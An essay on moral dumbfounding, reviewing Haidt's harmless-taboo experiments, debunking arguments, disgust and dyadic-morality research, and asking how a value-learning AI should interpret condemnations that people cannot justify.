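# Moral dumbfounding and what a value learner should infer from unexplained condemnation

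## The scenarios, the original experiment and the question for a value learner

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy introduced the term "moral dumbfounding" in 2000 and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". Researchers usually elicit it with a harmless-taboo scenario, a short story written so that people break a taboo without harming anyone. Many listeners condemn the act at once, offer reasons that do not fit the story, run out of them, and go on condemning it. Psychologists and philosophers have argued ever since about what this behaviour reveals, particularly whether people reason their way to moral judgments at all.

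The same behaviour poses a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values. Nobody can write those values down in full, so developers build value learners, systems that infer them from what people choose, rate and condemn. People's reasons make this easier. When someone objects to a shortcut because the bridge is icy, the learner can also infer which other shortcuts would be fine, but a dumbfounded person gives it only the objection.

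### Two stories

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with the best known of the scenarios. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, are travelling in France one summer. One night, alone in a cabin near the beach, they decide that sex with each other might be fun and would at least be something new. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The listener has to say whether it was OK.

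Most of these details are harmlessness stipulations, each of which rules out a harm that a listener might otherwise give as a reason. The two contraceptives rule out an inbred child, the enjoyment and new closeness rule out emotional damage, and the secrecy rules out distress to the family. According to Haidt, most people immediately say that the siblings did wrong and only then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraceptives. They predict that one of the siblings will suffer for it, although the story excludes that too. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

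In the companion story, a woman who works in a medical school's pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. The donor is already dead, so this cannibalism has no victim in the usual sense. But the story rules out fewer objections than the incest story does. A listener could still object that the donor consented only to research, and that objection doesn't depend on anyone being injured.

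### Harmless offences in Brazil and the United States

The method grew out of a dispute over what people count as a moral matter. Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists held that people everywhere treat a rule as moral when breaking it hurts someone or violates rights or justice, and treat other rules, such as wearing a school uniform, as conventions. Richard Shweder and other cultural psychologists held that many societies treat far more rules as moral. Shweder's group had found people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar condemning acts that Americans thought trivial, such as a widow eating fish. Turiel's side replied that the townspeople did see harm in this, because they believed fish would arouse the widow, who would then act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit.

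Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to get past that reply by using stories about offensive acts with no victim and by asking every listener whether anyone was hurt. Their interviewers spoke to 360 people in Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil and in Philadelphia. Each city had four groups of thirty, made up of richer adults, poorer adults, richer children and poorer children. In one story a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. In another a family eats its dog after a car kills it. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. Only adults heard the story in which a man has intercourse with a supermarket chicken before cooking and eating it. The Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let the researchers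 read the kissing story to children in its schools, and the researchers took the refusal as unwanted confirmation that the story was offensive.

After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether it would bother the listener to see it. Two further questions separated moral condemnation from distaste: whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether one of two countries had a bad custom if people did this often in one and never in the other.

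Social class made the largest difference. Poorer adults in Philadelphia called the acts universally wrong in 63% of cases, and students at an elite university there did so in 14%. The figures were 70% and 26% in Recife, and 64% and 29% in Porto Alegre. The gap remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who said that nobody was hurt but that the act would bother them. Haidt had not expected this. In *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt*, his notes on his own papers, he remarks that classes within each country differed more than the two countries did. But the class groups also differed in other ways. All the richer Philadelphians were white and all the poorer ones Black, the groups differed in religion and schooling, and the researchers recruited them in different ways. The study is therefore good evidence that many people condemn acts they call harmless, but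 much weaker evidence about what in their lives makes them do so.

Two of its smaller results matter for what came later. First, the kissing story was the only one of the five in which most adults named a possible harm. 36% thought the siblings might damage themselves, through guilt or disturbed sexual development, and 23% thought someone else might be harmed, usually the parents if they found out. The later Julie and Mark story looks like a version revised to remove these harms, since the siblings end up closer and nobody finds out. Second, in 11% of cases adults justified a condemnation by repeating the rule, saying for instance that it is wrong to eat your dog. In the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) treats such answers as the earliest recorded sign of dumbfounding.

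### The experiment of 2000

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy had the interviewer argue with participants, each of whom was given five tasks. Butterfill's lecture notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, describe the tasks and quote the manuscript at length. Two were the incest and cannibalism stories. A third was the Heinz dilemma, made famous by Lawrence Kohlberg, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Heinz served as the comparison because the experimenters expected people to reason about it, weighing the wife's life against the druggist's property.

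The remaining two tasks asked participants to do something rather than judge anyone's conduct. In one, the experimenter invited them to drink from a glass of juice, dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and invited them to drink again. In the other, he offered them two dollars to sign a sheet of paper and then rip it up. The sheet declared that the signer sold his or her soul, after death, to Scott Murphy, and a note at the bottom said the contract was not legal or binding. These tasks tested whether people would also refuse things without reasons when morality was not at issue.

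On every task the experimenter first asked for the judgment, or for the decision to drink or sign, and noted the answer and any argument for it. Then he argued the other side. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) quotes his instructions for the stories. If someone called the act wrong, he was mainly to answer that no harm was done and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. Afterwards participants rated how confused and irritated they felt, how confident they were, and how far they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling. The researchers also recorded when people under challenge seemed confused, took up and dropped arguments, made flat declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!", or said they could not find the words to explain their judgment.

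Participants made the fewest flat declarations about Heinz and significantly more about the incest. They admitted to being at a loss least often over Heinz, and significantly more often over the incest, the cannibalism and the sale of the soul. Someone who cannot explain why they refuse to sell their soul by signing a worthless piece of paper for two dollars is in much the same state as someone who cannot explain why they condemn Julie and Mark, even though the refusal involves no judgment of anyone's conduct. Whatever produces this state is therefore probably not specific to moral judgment.

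Later writers most often repeat the figures on how participants' judgments changed. At the start, 20% of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end of the questioning 32% did. So about two thirds still condemned the siblings after hearing the interviewer's arguments. Royzman and colleagues and Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, both take the rise from the manuscript.

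The result is striking, but the study was very small. McHugh gives the final sample as 30, and if so, the rise from 20% to 32% amounts to about four people. The work never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Lund University's psychology department did issue it as a 29-page report, *Moral dumbfounding*, by Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), with the authors in a different order, so it is not quite right to call it unpublished, as people often do. Most researchers still cite the manuscript.

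The remaining 68% includes everyone who still condemned the act at the end, whether or not they had a reason left, so it is also not a count of dumbfounded people, although Royzman and colleagues treat it as the study's implied estimate. McHugh points out that the original researchers never reported how many participants they classed as dumbfounded, or which response would have qualified. Researchers have since used two criteria. The strict one requires people to admit that they cannot think of any reasons. The looser one also counts unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong", which McHugh regards as a failure to give a reason and other researchers regard as the statement of a norm. Royzman and colleagues add that the manuscript does not give the exact wording of the interviewer's challenges, which matters because a participant who has heard "no harm was done" a few times may drop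 the subject out of politeness. Later experimenters, with larger samples, have disagreed sharply about how common dumbfounding is.

Not everyone who ran out of reasons seemed troubled by it, though the word "puzzled" in the definition suggests they would be. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said some participants were flustered and plainly reaching for an answer. Others calmly said that they didn't know, that they couldn't explain it, and that it was just wrong. Murphy, the honours student who ran the sessions, called these participants "comfortably dumbfounded".

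### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Haidt drew on results like these, and on a good deal of research outside moral psychology, to develop the social intuitionist model. Its central claim is that a moral judgment usually comes from an intuition, a quick and automatic sense that something is good or bad, and that reasoning follows when someone asks for a justification. On the older, rationalist picture, a person hearing about Julie and Mark acts like a judge, who weighs the evidence and acquits if there is none against them. On Haidt's picture, the person feels a flash of revulsion, immediately judges the act wrong, and then defends that judgment as a lawyer defends a client. The person can lose every argument and still hold the judgment, because the arguments did not produce it.

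The model still gives reasoning some role. Haidt thought that people affect each other's judgments by talking, mostly by prompting new intuitions, and that a person can, in rare cases, reason alone to a conclusion that goes against their first reaction. He presented the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact.

Turiel and two colleagues found that people who condemned abortion, pornography or incest tended to believe that these things did harm, and that people who did not condemn them tended not to believe it. They concluded that the beliefs led to the judgments. Haidt answered that the same correlation would appear if the judgments led to the beliefs. For example, a person who feels that abortion is wrong may for that reason come to think that life begins at conception. The correlation does not show whether the beliefs people give as reasons led to their judgments, and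 an outsider would need to know that to infer what they value.

Haidt was explicit that he was describing how people judge, not how they ought to. He cited the psychologist Jonathan Baron's evidence that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad results in public policy and the courts. So someone could accept the whole model and still not know whether the intuition about Julie and Mark deserves any trust, which is the question that matters for a value learner.

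### What a value learner has to work out

A value learner tries to recover a reward function, which represents a person's values by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person would prefer. It observes only behaviour, which also depends on things other than values. Suppose a guest declines the mushrooms at dinner. He may dislike mushrooms, he may like them but suspect that his host picked these in the woods, or he may have misheard and thought he was turning down more wine. His behaviour is the same in each case, but the first explanation concerns his values, the second his beliefs and the third an error. What the host should serve next week depends on which explanation is correct.

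People value some things for what they lead to, as most people value money, and others, called terminal values, for their own sake. The difference affects how far a learner can generalise from a value. If a guest avoids meat only for his health, good news about the health effects of meat should change what the host cooks, but the news is irrelevant if the guest thinks it wrong to eat animals.

To infer values from behaviour, the learner needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how values and beliefs turn into judgments, including mistaken ones. Mistakes can be noise or bias. Noise is random error that scatters judgments in both directions, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, and it averages out with more data. Bias is systematic error that pushes judgments one way, as when a rater marks down every answer that makes him queasy. More data from the same rater will only make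 the learner more confident in a wrong conclusion about his values.

A common model of choice allows for noise but not bias. In its simplest form, the odds that a person condemns an act grow exponentially with how bad the act is by that person's values. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore measures the badness, up to a scale that depends on how error-prone the person is. We can apply this model to the 2000 figures by treating the participants as a single judge. Before the interviewer argued with them, 80% condemned Julie and Mark and 20% did not, which gives odds of four to one and a badness of about 1.39. Afterwards the split was 68 to 32, which gives odds of about 2.1 to one and a badness of about 0.75. The model therefore implies that the siblings' act became little more than half as bad during the interview, although the facts about it had not changed.

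Something changed, perhaps because a few people came to believe the harmlessness stipulations, saw that they had made a mistake, or got tired of arguing. The model cannot represent any of these causes, so anything that pushes the judgments in one direction ends up in the reward function.

A learner with a better choice model would have to choose among at least four accounts of the verdict. On the error reading, the condemnation is a mistake caused by an aversion that works well enough in ordinary cases but misfires in this one, and it shows nothing about what the person values here. On the harm-belief reading, the person still thinks the act did, could or will hurt someone, despite what the story stipulates. On the terminal-value reading, the person values the rule against incest, or something sacred that the rule protects, for its own sake. On the tacit-knowledge reading, the condemnation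 reflects experience, the person's own or inherited from earlier generations, that the person cannot put into words.

The choice has practical consequences. McHugh recounts that in January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament unanimously rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. The vote took less than a minute, and nobody discussed the substance. A member of such a committee might condemn Julie and Mark, find no reason that survives questioning, and then ask a value learner to help her decide how to vote.

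If her verdict was an error, the learner should give it no weight and consult her other values, including her attachment to personal freedom. If it rested on a belief about harm, she cares about the harm, and the learner should find out what usually happens to adult siblings who sleep together and to their families. If the evidence shows that they come to no harm, she would want to know and would presumably vote differently. If the rule is a terminal value, that research is irrelevant, and the learner should ask how much she would give up to uphold the rule, since she may also dislike sending the police into people's bedrooms. If she has tacit knowledge, her verdict is evidence about the world. The learner should then treat it as a ward manager treats an experienced nurse's unease about a patient whose readings are all normal. It should be slow to change the law and look for a danger that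 nobody has yet thought to measure.

These four answers partly overlap. The error and harm-belief readings agree that the committee member has no real objection to what Julie and Mark do in the story as Haidt wrote it. They differ only over real siblings, whose circumstances cannot be stipulated. The terminal-value and tacit-knowledge readings both support her objection for now, and differ only if someone can show that the rule no longer guards against anything. A learner that has only her verdict on the story cannot tell which of the four readings is correct, a difficulty that the theory of reward inference makes precise.

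## The view that the condemnation is a mistake

The best case for calling the committee member's verdict on Julie and Mark an error starts from the origin of the reaction.

1. Humans evolved an aversion to sex with close relatives because the children of such unions are less healthy.
2. Julie's pill and Mark's condom remove that danger.
3. The aversion responds to the fact that the two are brother and sister, and it does not weaken when the danger goes.
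4. Listeners would therefore condemn the act whether or not anything was wrong with it, so their condemnation is no evidence that something is.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It attacks the grounds for a belief and leaves open whether the belief is true. An observation supports a claim only if the observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If 80% of listeners condemn the siblings whether or not they run a real risk, a condemnation is not evidence about the risk. A parallel argument applies to the woman in the pathology lab, with infection as the risk instead of inbreeding.

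### Singer, Greene and Haidt

Most of the argument for this view comes from the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer used Julie and Mark only to show that the judgment comes before the reasons. He used evolution to explain a different pair of cases. Most people would throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Singer argued that because our ancestors could kill only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, humans developed an immediate emotional reaction to that kind of violence. Killing by throwing a railway switch became possible only in the last century or two, and he saw no moral importance in how long a way of killing has been possible. The contraceptive pill is more recent than the railway switch, so the same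 reasoning seems to apply to Julie and Mark.

Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) explains why a reaction like this would fail to adjust. His main example is punishment. People enjoy seeing wrongdoers punished, much as they eat because they are hungry and not because they have studied nutrition. Natural selection could instead have given them a wish for future cooperation and left them to work out when punishing someone would secure it. Greene calls the emotions behind punishment blunt biological instruments, because they lead people to punish even when it does no good. He attributes the incest taboo to the avoidance of birth defects, and his account of punishment can be extended to it. Someone averse to sex with siblings will avoid inbreeding without ever having heard of it, and because the aversion never depended on thoughts about babies, contraception cannot remove it.

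Greene also describes how to catch someone rationalising. In his example, a friend, Alice, praises some of her dates for their wit and complains that others are self-absorbed, but she has liked every man above six foot four and nobody shorter. To show that her reasons are rationalisations, you need a factor that predicts her judgments and has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives. Greene finds such a factor in the interviews that Haidt, Koller and Dias held in Brazil and Philadelphia. Whether an act would bother the interviewees predicted their condemnation better than whether they thought it hurt anyone.

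It is a mistake to cite Haidt as having shown that condemnations of harmless acts are errors. His model concerns only how people judge, and he did not draw that conclusion from it. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012) he treated sanctity as one of the foundations of morality, alongside others such as care and fairness, and argued that educated Westerners overlook moral concerns that much of the world takes seriously.

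### Growing up with a brother or sister

The claim that the aversion evolved goes back to Edward Westermarck, who proposed in 1891 that children who grow up together become sexually indifferent or averse to each other. He thought this aversion also produced the moral rule against incest. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these marriages produced fewer children and more divorces than other marriages. But Wolf studied how the couples behaved and did not measure what they thought of other people's incest.

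Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis*, tested the moral half of the proposal. They asked 186 students in California to rank nineteen acts from least to most wrong, including sex and marriage between relatives, smoking dope, child molestation and a husband killing his wife. They then averaged each student's ranks for brother-sister sex and brother-sister marriage, and compared that average with the number of years the student had lived with opposite-sex siblings before age eighteen.

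Sibling incest averaged 11.5 among students who had lived with an opposite-sex sibling and 9.4 among those who had not. The correlation with years of co-residence was 0.29, and it was higher for men with sisters (0.40) than for women with brothers (0.23).

If long co-residence predicted condemnation only because traditional families live together longer and hold strict views, years spent with a same-sex sibling should predict it too, but that correlation was 0.01. Controlling for the parents' attitudes to sex made the relation for opposite-sex siblings slightly stronger. Among the thirteen students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step- or adoptive siblings, the correlation was 0.61, even though no child they had with those siblings would have been inbred. The sample is very small, but this result is the study's best support for the claim that the reaction does not adjust, because the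 students' condemnation followed a childhood cue they knew was misleading.

*The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), a follow-up by the same researchers, drew on more than 600 people and added a second cue, seeing one's mother care for a newborn sibling. Older siblings who had seen this condemned incest more strongly, and for them more years together made no difference. But the groups that gave moral judgments were small, at 47 and 30 people. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016), also a small study, found a conflicting result, that years spent with a same-sex sibling affected moral judgments but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not.

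If the correlations hold up, co-residence passes Greene's test. It predicts how harshly people judge strangers, yet nobody who condemns Julie and Mark cites their own years of living with a brother or sister as the reason. But it predicts only part of the variation between people. When Lieberman and colleagues put all their variables into a single model, the model accounted for 11% of the variation in the rankings.

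### From an aversion to a rule

Disliking something is also different from thinking it wrong for everyone. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts*, describes two gaps between the aversion to incest and the taboo against it. First, people feel the aversion toward those they grew up with, but the taboo is about siblings. Second, the aversion is to doing it oneself, while the taboo applies to everyone. Many people would be revolted to eat pig brains but don't object to others doing so.

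Cofnas rereads a study of Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up in groups of about fifteen and ate, slept and showered together. If Westermarck was right, these children should grow up to condemn sex between members of a group. The researchers gave former kibbutz children two stories modelled on Julie and Mark, one about siblings and one about members of the same group. Those who had lived longer with their group were no more likely to condemn the couple from the same group. In another survey, people ranked ten acts, with 1 as the most wrong. Those who had lived longer with their group ranked sex between classmates as slightly more wrong, but its average rank was 8.9, next to converting to another religion. Sex between siblings averaged 3.8.

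He prefers to explain the taboo as a rule people made after noticing the effects of inbreeding. In a survey of sixty cultures, the anthropologist William Durham found twenty in which people said incest produces unhealthy offspring. Many societies, including Western ones, may later have forgotten why they had the rule. The taboo is also less universal than we would expect if it were an instinct, since commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred marrying their siblings for at least two and a half centuries.

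The debunking argument can still work after this change. A rule that people made to prevent sickly children loses that purpose when no child can result, just as an instinct would. But the argument is weaker, because people who made a rule after watching what happened in families may have seen other things worth preventing.

### Disgust and the condemnations people gave up

Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who teaches law, distrusts these reactions because of their record. In *Hiding from humanity*, Nussbaum (2004) argues against letting disgust guide the law, which the bioethicist Leon Kass had urged in his defence of the "wisdom of repugnance". When Sanchez, in *Discussing Disgust*, asked her where disgust did particular harm in public policy, she began with the laws on same-sex relations. In 1959 the English judge Patrick Devlin had argued that if a society genuinely found homosexuality abominable,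 it had the right to eradicate it. Parliament legalised sex between men in private in England and Wales in 1967, and many people now think the old laws were plainly unjust. Devlin's contemporaries were at least as sure of their revulsion as Haidt's participants were of theirs, and would probably have had as much trouble defending it.

Nussbaum also explains why disgust has such a bad record. In a passage reprinted in First Things' *Two kinds of disgust*, she distinguishes disgust at things like bodily waste and corpses, which often protects people from disease, from what she calls projective disgust. In projective disgust, people treat a group of human beings as if they too could contaminate others. In *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (2010), first published in The Nation, she adds that no emotion should be trusted without checking it against moral principles, but that disgust is singularly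 irrational because it involves rejecting some aspect of ourselves.

The record gives good reason to doubt a verdict that has only disgust behind it. It does not show how often such verdicts are wrong, since a fair count would also have to include the cases where people felt disgust, for example at cheating or hypocrisy, and still think they were right. We also need a reason to prefer the newer view before we can call a change of mind a correction. For homosexuality there is an obvious one, because the old laws ruined the lives of people who were hurting nobody.

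That reason only partly applies to Julie and Mark. It is a strong reason not to send them to prison, which is the sort of question Nussbaum is mainly concerned with. But a listener could fully accept it and still think the siblings should not have had sex.

### Does the argument debunk every value?

Evolution has presumably shaped most of what people care about. Kin selection, the process by which genes spread when their carriers help relatives, explains why parents love their own children more than other people's. If an evolutionary cause were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit this love as well as the aversion to incest.

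Greene sees the danger and does not claim that every by-product of evolution is misguided. He gives love for adopted children as one that is not. He asks whether he should feel uneasy about loving his children more than others if the only reason is that they share his genes. He calls this one of the most fundamental moral questions of the age and leaves it unanswered in that essay. Singer thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is a rational intuition, because evolution gave people no general concern for strangers, and that the feeling about the footbridge is not. But he admits that it is hard even to say what makes a moral judgment rational.

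Derek Leben, in *When Psychology Undermines Beliefs*, offers a narrower test. A psychological explanation undermines a belief when the belief rests on an intuition, the mechanism behind the intuition is unreliable for the matter at hand, and any other evidence for the belief is rationalisation. Most moral beliefs pass this test because people can usually defend them in several ways. Dumbfounded people closely fit the conditions for being undermined, since they have already given up their other reasons. But a mother trying to explain why she loves her own child more than a stranger's may also run out of reasons quickly.

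Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that sweeping arguments of this kind face a dilemma. The debunker has to show that a process is both the main basis of a set of beliefs and defective. Clearly defective processes tend to have little influence. For instance, experiments that made people feel disgust for unrelated reasons shifted their moral ratings slightly or not at all. But processes with a large influence tend not to be clearly defective. Evolution, for example, also gave people compassion and a sense of fairness, which on most accounts of morality lead them towards right judgments at least some of the time.

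The claim that a process is defective is partly a moral claim. Nearly everyone agrees that the order of the questions in a survey has no bearing on right and wrong, so a judgment that depends on the order is suspect. There is no such agreement about kinship. The debunker points out that the aversion responds to Julie and Mark being siblings and takes no account of danger, but someone who believes that siblings should not sleep together will answer that it ought to respond to kinship. The argument persuades only people who already think that kinship matters because of its consequences.

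Kumar and May also report a reply from the philosopher Peter Railton, who holds that emotional reactions often reflect knowledge that people cannot put into words. On his view, listeners who condemn Julie and Mark are responding to harms that incest regularly causes and that the siblings escaped by luck. We likewise blame drunk drivers who get home safely. The harms are real. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (2024) lists mental illness, substance abuse and sexual problems among the effects, which can be severe, but it discusses them mainly in connection with child sexual abuse, often of a younger child by an older one. This evidence supports a strong aversion to incest in general, but it is much less relevant to two willing adults.

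Singer and Greene ask whether a verdict is good evidence of what is right, whereas a value learner has to determine whether it is good evidence of what a particular person values. A value can come from natural selection and still be the person's own, as a parent's love is. To treat someone's verdict on Julie and Mark as an error, the learner therefore needs evidence about her, such as whether she would disown the reaction once she understood it. Greene seems to be someone who would. He writes that understanding where his impulse to punish came from makes him less inclined to obey it, and that the same goes for any "hang-ups" he may have about harmless sexual behaviour. Another person could accept all the same research and still condemn the siblings without feeling she had made a mistake.

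### Noise or bias

People who dismiss these verdicts sometimes call them noise without distinguishing noise from bias, which is the larger problem. Kumar and May use "noise" for framing effects, in which the wording or order of questions shifts people's answers, and they cite an analysis in which about 80% of the moral intuitions studied did not change. A learner can deal with much of the remaining noise by varying the order of questions and averaging the answers.

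Random error cannot explain the verdict on Julie and Mark. In the simple choice model, someone who sees nothing good or bad in an act condemns it half the time, and someone who thinks it is fine condemns it less often. Random error therefore cannot produce a majority against the siblings among people who have no objection, let alone the four-to-one majority in the 2000 experiment. Singer, Greene and Nussbaum must all assume a bias, an aversion that pushes people towards condemning. Nussbaum's argument depends on it most plainly, since random error would not have kept homosexuality illegal for centuries.

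Evolution could easily produce a bias like this. The philosopher Daniel Kelly, whose argument Kumar and May set out, holds that disgust evolved to protect people from infection and works on the principle "better safe than sorry". Suppose that touching something infected is a hundred times as bad as needlessly avoiding something clean. Recoiling is then the better policy whenever the chance of infection is above about 1%. At a chance of 2%, it is the right policy even though 98 in every hundred recoils are unnecessary, and all these mistakes are in the direction of too much caution. Recoiling is an error only for someone with good reason to think the thing is clean, as when the experimenter has sterilised the cockroach.

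To correct for a bias that most people share, a learner needs an estimate of its size from another source, and the co-residence research provides a rough one. Living with an opposite-sex sibling was associated with a difference of about two places in where people ranked sibling incest on a list of nineteen acts. If the learner treats that whole difference as bias and subtracts it, sibling incest still ranks at 9.4, close to the middle of the list. Students who had never lived with an opposite-sex sibling ranked it there, so their ranking cannot be due to an aversion acquired by growing up with one.

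## The view that people still believe someone is harmed

Students who had never lived with an opposite-sex sibling may have condemned incest because they believed it hurts people. The debunking argument assumes that listeners accept the stipulations that no one was harmed and condemn Julie and Mark anyway. Listeners who do not accept them are condemning something they believe is harmful, so only their factual beliefs are left to debunk.

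### Agent, victim and damage

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, the psychologists Schein and Gray (2018) build a general theory of moral judgment on this idea. They introduce it with an example that uses an invented verb. A man intentionally "gished" a little girl, and she cried. Readers don't know what gishing is, but they immediately take the man to have done something immoral, because he acted on purpose and she suffered.

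The theory takes its name from the pair, or dyad, of agent and victim. It holds that people judge an act by how closely it resembles a template in which an intentional agent causes damage to someone vulnerable. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old fits this template almost perfectly. A one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly fits it, because toddlers intend little and ants feel little. Most disputed acts, such as prostitution, lie in between.

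Schein and Gray think a moral judgment needs a broken norm and a bad feeling as well as harm, and they use harm to separate the immoral from the merely odd. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few people would call him immoral.

On this view, condemnation depends on the harm the judge perceives, whether or not that harm is real. Shweder's Brahmin informants thought it very wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral, because they believed the son's vegetarian diet purified the dead man, whose soul would otherwise suffer forever. When perceptions of harm change, moral judgments can change too. People in the ancient world generally permitted masturbation, but in the early 1700s an anonymous pamphlet called *Onania* described its "frightful consequences" and set off a moral panic. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized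 When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) adds the example of smoking, which people long regarded as a personal choice but began to condemn when they learned that second-hand smoke harms children.

Schein and Gray also think that condemning an act leads people to see victims in it. This effect and the effect of perceived harm on condemnation reinforce each other in what they call the dyadic loop. This makes the theory harder to test, because Haidt's objection to Turiel's correlations applies to the theory too. Only experiments that change the perceived harm can show whether it causes condemnation.

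The theory reverses the usual interpretation of moral dumbfounding. Schein and Gray compare the dumbfounded participant to someone who is afraid of flying. If an interviewer forbids that person to mention danger, the person will soon have nothing to say, and the interviewer will have learned nothing about why they are afraid. Schein and Gray argue that Haidt's interviewer did the same thing when he kept answering that no harm was done.

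They also cite the 1993 interviews, in which 45% of adults called the brother and sister's kiss universally wrong and 64% thought it deserved punishment. Most adults named a possible victim in that story, as the theory predicts, but most did not in the other four.

### Seeing victims in a hurry

A defender of the theory can answer that people perceive harm quickly, whereas the interviewers in 1993 asked their questions slowly and explicitly. On Haidt's account, people reach a verdict first and then search for a victim, which takes effort, so people in a hurry should report less harm than people with time to think.

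Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested this view in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. As Schein and Gray describe the experiment, participants rated the immorality and harmfulness of acts that were plainly harmful, such as murder, plainly harmless, such as taking the bus, or offensive but supposedly harmless, such as rubbing excrement on a Bible. The half who had to answer quickly and intuitively perceived more harm than the half who had ample time and were told to think carefully. In other experiments in the paper, people associated supposedly harmless wrongs with physical pain and with the misery of children, so they apparently did not mean "harm" only as a metaphor.

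The result counts against the idea that harm is always an afterthought, but it is weaker evidence that hurried people pictured a victim, because someone who dislikes an act and has only a moment to rate it may rate it badly on any scale they are given. Schein and Gray tried to address this in later experiments, in which people sorted acts as harmful or not as fast as they could. People took about 600 milliseconds to sort murder and rape, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. When people sorted acts as immoral or not, their speeds followed much the same order, and the pattern remained after Schein and Gray controlled for how negative the acts seemed in general.

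In another of these experiments, an association test, the more strongly people classed incest, bestiality and prostitution as immoral, the more closely they linked them with harm rather than disloyalty. Comparing harm with disgust would have been a harder test. The researchers did compare the two for genetically modified food, and found that perceived harm accounted for thirty times as much of the variation in condemnation as disgust did. They acknowledge that these were correlations between people's own ratings.

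In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants rated how harmful, impure and wrong various acts were. Harm and impurity each predicted wrongness when both were in the analysis. Impurity predicted wrongness more strongly for acts people did to themselves than for acts they did to others, while harm predicted it about equally for both. So perceived harm probably contributes to most condemnation, but it does not obviously account for all of it.

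### How far "harm" can stretch

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012), among the early critics of the theory, praised an earlier version as provocative but called its most interesting claims "almost assuredly wrong". A later essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology defends Haidt's view that morality has several foundations and accuses Gray and his colleagues of a bait and switch. According to the essay, they rely on a weak version of the hypothesis, in which "harm" covers damage to a person, a group, an institution or even something spiritual.

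The accusation has some merit. Schein and Gray allow that a value such as purity can itself be the vulnerable thing that an act damages, though they expect people to see concrete suffering as an eventual result, and they admit that nobody had tested this. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* similarly treats offences against purity as "higher-order harms", which make sense only to someone who has adopted a particular worldview. Toddlers dislike seeing others suffer but are happy to touch excrement, and children have to learn a good deal before eating pork seems wrong to them.

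The kind of harm people have in mind matters a great deal for a value learner. If the committee member from the Scottish Parliament thinks sibling incest causes depression, a study of siblings could show that she is wrong. If she thinks it damages the sanctity of the family, no study of siblings' health would be relevant, and she is close to valuing the rule for its own sake. The harm-belief reading therefore differs from the terminal-value reading only when the harm could turn out to be absent.

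Gray's book *Outraged* (2025) applies the theory to politics. Its opening pages, quoted by Econlib, repeat the claim that people condemn acts according to how much they seem to victimise someone vulnerable. Endeavors' *Outrage Explained* gives the example of abortion, where one side wants to protect potential life and the other the rights and safety of women. Gray also gives an evolutionary explanation for why people see harm so readily. According to a short Publishers Weekly review, also titled *Outraged*, Gray argues that humans spent most of their history in fear of physical danger and evolved minds that interpret threats very broadly.

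If he is right, a person's belief in harm can be sincere and still biased. The learner would then need to correct for that bias, even if it found none in her values.

### What students made of the stipulations

None of this shows what people believe about Julie and Mark in particular, but Royzman and colleagues asked them. In the first of their three studies, 24 undergraduates in a social psychology course read the story and rated how believable its stipulations were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100 (completely believable).

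The students accepted that the siblings would keep the episode secret (an average rating of 83). They doubted that the siblings would keep to their decision not to do it again (37), and they did not believe that the relationship would come through undamaged (about 25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). All 24 students rated at least one of these four stipulations below the middle of the scale, and 16 rated at least one at 10 or less. The students also said how the episode would affect the siblings' lives in the real world and how sure they were. On a scale from -100 (certain damage) to 100 (certain benefit), the average was about -68.

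The researchers had removed the question about whether the act was OK, so the students were not defending a judgment they had just given. But the last credulity check is very hard to pass, because hardly anything two people do together is certain to have no bad consequences for them or anyone close to them. The study also had no comparison story, such as one about a brother and sister who start a business. Some of the disbelief may therefore have nothing to do with incest. The doubts about the relationship are better evidence, and they are consistent with an earlier study by Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009), in which perceived harm predicted how people judged the siblings and a general tendency to feel disgust did not.

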